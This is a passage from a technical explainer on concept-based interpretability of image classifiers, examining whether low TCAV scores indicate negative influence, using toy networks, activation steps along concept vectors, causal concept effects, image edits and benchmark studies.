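| Zebra logit | Position of the photos | Slope there | TCAV score | Effect of going from no stripes to full stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
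| −0.6a | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.4 |
| −a + 3 × max(0, a − 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| 6a − a² | 4 | −2 | 0 | +8 |
| 3 × min(a, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

All four networks give a score of 0, but stripes count against zebra only in the first.

In the second network, a small step towards stripes lowers the logit, which falls to −1 at a = 1. A ReLU then becomes active, and the logit rises back to 0 at a = 1.5 and to 5 at a = 4.

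The third network's photos are already striped. The logit peaks at a = 3, so adding slightly more of the stripes direction lowers it, but removing the stripes would also lower it, by 8. TCAV is prone to this error because it scores images of the class, which often already contain the concept.

The fourth network's logit saturates at a = 2, so its slope at a = 4 is zero, although removing the stripes would lower the logit by 6. Switching from probabilities to logits does not help here, because the logit itself is flat.

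### Stepping along the CAV

The cheapest intervention changes the activations instead of the pictures:

1. Scale the CAV to length 1 and find the average positions of striped and random pictures along it, say 7 and 3.
2. Move each zebra photo's activations along the CAV to 7 to add stripes, and to 3 to remove them. Run the remaining layers each time and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat with random CAVs of length 1, using steps of the same length.

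The results to expect are as follows.

| Influence of stripes | Adding stripes | Removing stripes | Random steps of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Output falls | Output rises | Smaller changes |
| None | No more change than in random steps | No more change than in random steps | Changes of similar size |
| Positive | Output rises | Output falls | Smaller changes |
| Unclear, because the steps are too long | Output falls | Output falls | Output falls |

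The last row describes damage caused by too long a step. Moving the activations far in almost any direction can make them unlike those of any real picture, and the network's confidence in every class may then fall. An analyst who only added stripes could mistake this drop for a negative influence.

With 200 random CAVs and 100 photos, the procedure requires about 40,000 passes through the later layers, but no new pictures of stripes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent the correctness of an answer, uses a stricter control. It tests a random direction and also the part of that direction perpendicular to the studied direction, so that this second control contains none of the studied direction.

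The size of the step matters as much as the controls. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which explains why a classifier outputs one class rather than another, removes a concept by subtracting the activation's projection onto the CAV, which sets the position along the CAV to 0. In the example above, random pictures lie at 3, so the subtraction would go 3 units past their usual level. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, instead bases its interventions on the top and bottom quantiles of the observed concept activations, which keeps the changes within a realistic range.

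A concept that lowers a class's logit may be missing from most photos of that class. Few zebra photos show the sea, for example, so there is little sea to remove. The analyst can still add the sea direction to zebra photos, and can also remove it from seaside photos of other animals and measure how their zebra logit changes.

Stepping along the CAV has two limits. If the network is linear after the chosen layer, the change in the logit equals the sensitivity times the length of the step, so the test gives the same sign as TCAV. Any fault in the CAV also affects the step. For example, if the stripes vector partly encodes grassland, the step adds grassland as well as stripes.

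*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that combine images with text, uses such steps because linear classifiers often find features that have no causal role in the model. A large effect shows that the network responds to the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction means "stripes".

### Concepts without a single direction

Some concepts have no single direction to step along. Suppose the zebra logit is a², where a is a picture's position on an axis with thin-striped pictures at +3, bold-striped ones at −3 and random pictures at 0. If the CAV points towards +3, and 90 of 100 zebra photos lie at −3 and the other 10 at +3, those 90 have a negative sensitivity and the score is 0.10. Yet moving any of the 100 photos to 0, where pictures without stripes lie, would lower its zebra logit.

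There are two warning signs. With equal numbers of thin and bold stripes, the striped pictures have the same average position as the random ones, so step 1 of the procedure gives a distance of zero. The best single cut-off along the axis also recognises only one kind of stripe, so accuracy can't exceed 75%.

Wenkmann and Garreau describe two methods for such concepts. Concept activation regions use a support vector machine with a kernel, so the boundary around the concept can be curved. Concept gradients represent the concept with a non-linear function. If the fitted function were a², the direction of "more stripes" would be negative at a = −3 and positive at a = +3. The logit rises in that direction for all 100 photos, so a score based on it would be 1 instead of 0.10.

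A low score based on a concept region can have a different meaning. If an analyst reports the share of zebra photos that fall inside the stripes region, a low share means that few photos show stripes as the network represents them. It doesn't indicate whether stripes raise or lower the output. A slope measured using a curved boundary is still only a slope, so the analyst has to change the concept by a finite amount to measure its effect.

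### Editing the concept in the picture

Editing the pictures avoids the CAV altogether. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over images, and "do" means intervening to set the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. If the output is a class probability, a CaCE of −0.3 means adding the concept lowers that probability by 0.3 on average. The neutral value is 0, whereas in TCAV it is 0.5. Like a mean sensitivity, CaCE can hide opposite effects on different images.

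Goyal and colleagues object that TCAV scores can reflect correlation rather than influence. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photos, but the network has learned to recognise bicycles without using cars. Editing out the cars would barely change the bicycle output, but a correlational method could still produce cars as an explanation.

They tested this with pictures of a single bar, which a small network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, so they could measure the true effect of colour by changing it. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Changing the colour had an effect of 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58 and a TCAV score of 1.00.

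A simple model shows how such a small correlation can have a large effect. Suppose one unit of a layer records redness and another records whether the bar is horizontal, and the analyst takes both the red and the green pictures from the 60/40 data. Then 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so the red mean minus the green mean is (1, 0.2). If the network ignores colour and the horizontal logit rises by 5 per unit of the second component, that logit's sensitivity to "red" is 5 × 0.2 = +1 for every image. The vertical logit falls at the same rate, so its sensitivity is −1.

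Red then scores 1 for horizontal and 0 for vertical, and the 0 would look like strong negative influence. But recolouring a vertical bar changes the activations by (1, 0) and leaves its logit unchanged. A step along the CAV would not reveal the error, because it changes both units and also lowers the vertical logit.

The criticism therefore applies to the concept vector more than to the derivative. In this example, an analyst could remove the correlation by using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in both sets.

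Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV also gave colour an importance of zero when colour and orientation were uncorrelated. They treat this as the correct score for an irrelevant concept. The intervention supports that reading, but a score of zero alone would not.

### What editing costs

Recolouring a bar is easy, but removing the stripes from a zebra photo usually requires a generative model, which can introduce errors. Goyal and colleagues trained one to produce pairs of images that differed only in the concept. The estimates for the bars were close to the truth when the model generated both images, but often too small when it edited a real image to make the second. In one version of the data, the true effect was 0.39 and the estimate was 0.04, which an analyst could easily mistake for no influence.

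Two proposed checks test the generator. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The second uses a random label unrelated to the images, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, against an expected maximum of about 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both does not prove that it is right.

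The definition also assumes that an edit can change one concept and leave the others unchanged. This is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts such as the colours in the Elements data, so an edit that adds red measures the effect of red relative to the colour it replaced.

### Low scores compared with edited faces

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) compared TCAV scores with the results of editing celebrity portraits. Their network classified faces as attractive or not, according to labels in the CelebA data. They used an image generator to change one feature in faces that the network had classified as not attractive, then measured how often the classification switched to attractive. In the table, "removal" scores use the reversed CAV on faces that have the feature.

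| Edit | TCAV score, women | Faces that switch, women | TCAV score, men | Faces that switch, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a big nose | 0.31 | 0% | 0.27 | 0.4% |
| Remove a big nose | 0.75 | 57.4% | 0.71 | 14.7% |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.18 | 17.7% | 0.29 | 10.9% |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.84 | 0% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Add arched eyebrows | 1.00 | 3.4% | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.01 | 8.5% | 0.01 | 21.4% |

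For big noses, the low score and the edits agree that the feature counts against the class.

Bushy eyebrows are harder to interpret. Their low scores can still be right even though adding them made some faces switch to attractive, because a score of 0.18 means that 18% of faces had a positive sensitivity, and about the same share switched. The edits that removed bushy eyebrows are stronger evidence against a negative influence, because they should have raised the output, but no face switched. The output could still have risen without reaching the point where the answer changes. To check this, the analyst would need the change in the logit for each face.

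The clearest conflict is in the last row. Only about 1% of the men had a positive sensitivity to the removal of arched eyebrows, yet removing them changed the prediction to attractive for 21.4%. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated features influenced the TCAV scores. In their causal model of the data, make-up increases the chance of arched eyebrows, so the CAV might partly encode make-up.

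The comparison is inexact because the edited faces were all labelled young, while the TCAV scores cover all ages. The generator also represents age only as young or old, so it can make a face look younger while changing the eyebrows, and the younger look could switch the answer by itself. A useful control is to pass each face through the generator with its original features and subtract any resulting change.

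### Edits that change several things

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained an image generator with a separate setting for each of seven signs that doctors use to assess skin lesions. They raised each setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six fixed, and recorded the change in the melanoma logit. A second network measured which signs had actually changed.

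Raising the setting for pigmentation increased the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased another sign, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Changing only the overall colour of the images also moved the melanoma logit, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier.

Side effects can also hide an influence. Raising the setting for blood vessels changed the melanoma logit by only +0.29 on average across six classifiers, which looks like little or no influence. The researchers used a regression to divide this effect among the measured changes. The change in blood vessels contributed between +0.40 and +1.25, while accompanying falls in other signs contributed between −0.12 and −0.77. This division is tentative because the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logit. Still, an edit's small total effect is weak evidence of no influence unless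 the analyst has checked what else the edit changed.

Rahman and colleagues also ran the edits on 18 networks trained with shuffled diagnoses, which had no real signs of melanoma to learn. They still found a significant positive effect in 13% of the combinations of network, sign and starting images. These networks serve as a baseline, as random concepts do for TCAV. Because logits vary more in some networks than in others, the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of that network's logits before comparing the effects.

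### Networks with a known answer

Researchers have also tested TCAV on networks they trained to rely on a concept to a known degree. This tests the method rather than a particular low score, because retraining produces a different network from the one the analyst wants to explain.

In the caption experiment of Kim and colleagues, the noise level was the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. The four levels ranged from 0%, where the caption always named the class, to 100%, where it was always random. The researchers built the caption concept from captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled. Accuracy on images without captions served as an approximate answer key. For cabs, it showed that the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the score for the picture concept was correctly high throughout.

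Although that answer key has no negative values, the same set-up could provide a known case of negative influence. If a network has learned to use the captions, the word "cab" should lower its output for cucumber, so a concept made from "cab" captions should have a low TCAV score for that class.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. They trained ten networks to recognise the same ten kinds of scene. In the first network's training data, a dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. In the second network's data, dogs appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to the tenth, where they appeared in all ten. A dog becomes less useful for identifying a scene as more kinds of scene contain one.

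Removing the dogs confirmed this. The first network's accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%, while the tenth network's fell only from 95% to 93%. Yang and Kim then measured how much each network's attribution to the dog exceeded the tenth network's. Of the methods they compared, TCAV followed the drops in accuracy most closely.

This supports using TCAV to compare how much a model relies on a concept, but the difference between two scores doesn't show which score would mean no influence. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by 0.3, and so do scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The test therefore cannot show whether a low score means negative influence.

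The benchmark included something close to a concept with a known negative influence. In another network, trained on scenes with all kinds of pasted objects, removing the object made the network more confident in most of the scenes it had classified correctly. Yang and Kim used these pairs of images, with and without the object, only to test methods that explain single images. TCAV does not do this, so it was not tested on them. The objects also covered part of the scene, so they may have lowered the network's confidence only by hiding the background.

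A more recent test has the same gap. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 networks to detect one sign each, using pairs of skin images that differed strongly in that sign but little in the other six. To pass, a method only had to give the correct sign the largest positive influence. Editing passed in all 16 networks, the researchers' own version of TCAV in 11, and Captum's default version in none of the three networks they tried it on. TCAV did worse partly because some of the tested layers had only a linear step after them, so each run scored 0 or 1. Several other signs had large negative effects, which the researchers chose not to interpret.

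An earlier attempt in the same study shows that the expected answer in such a test also needs checking. The researchers had trained a network on images with high and low values for the blue-whitish veil, but almost all the values were close to zero, and the two groups differed more in blood vessels than in the veil. The edits showed that the network responded strongly to blood vessels, so the editing method failed the test, while TCAV passed because its concept images came from the same flawed labels.

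None of these experiments tested whether TCAV gives a low score to a concept known to lower the output, though the pasted dogs offer a simple way to do so. In the network that saw dogs only in bamboo forests, a dog should lower the "bedroom" output. The analyst can check this by pasting dogs into bedroom photos and comparing the effect with that of grey patches of the same size. In the network that saw dogs in every scene, a dog should change the output little more than a patch does. If TCAV's signs are reliable, the dog concept should score close to 0 for "bedroom" in the first network and fall within the random-concept baseline in the second.
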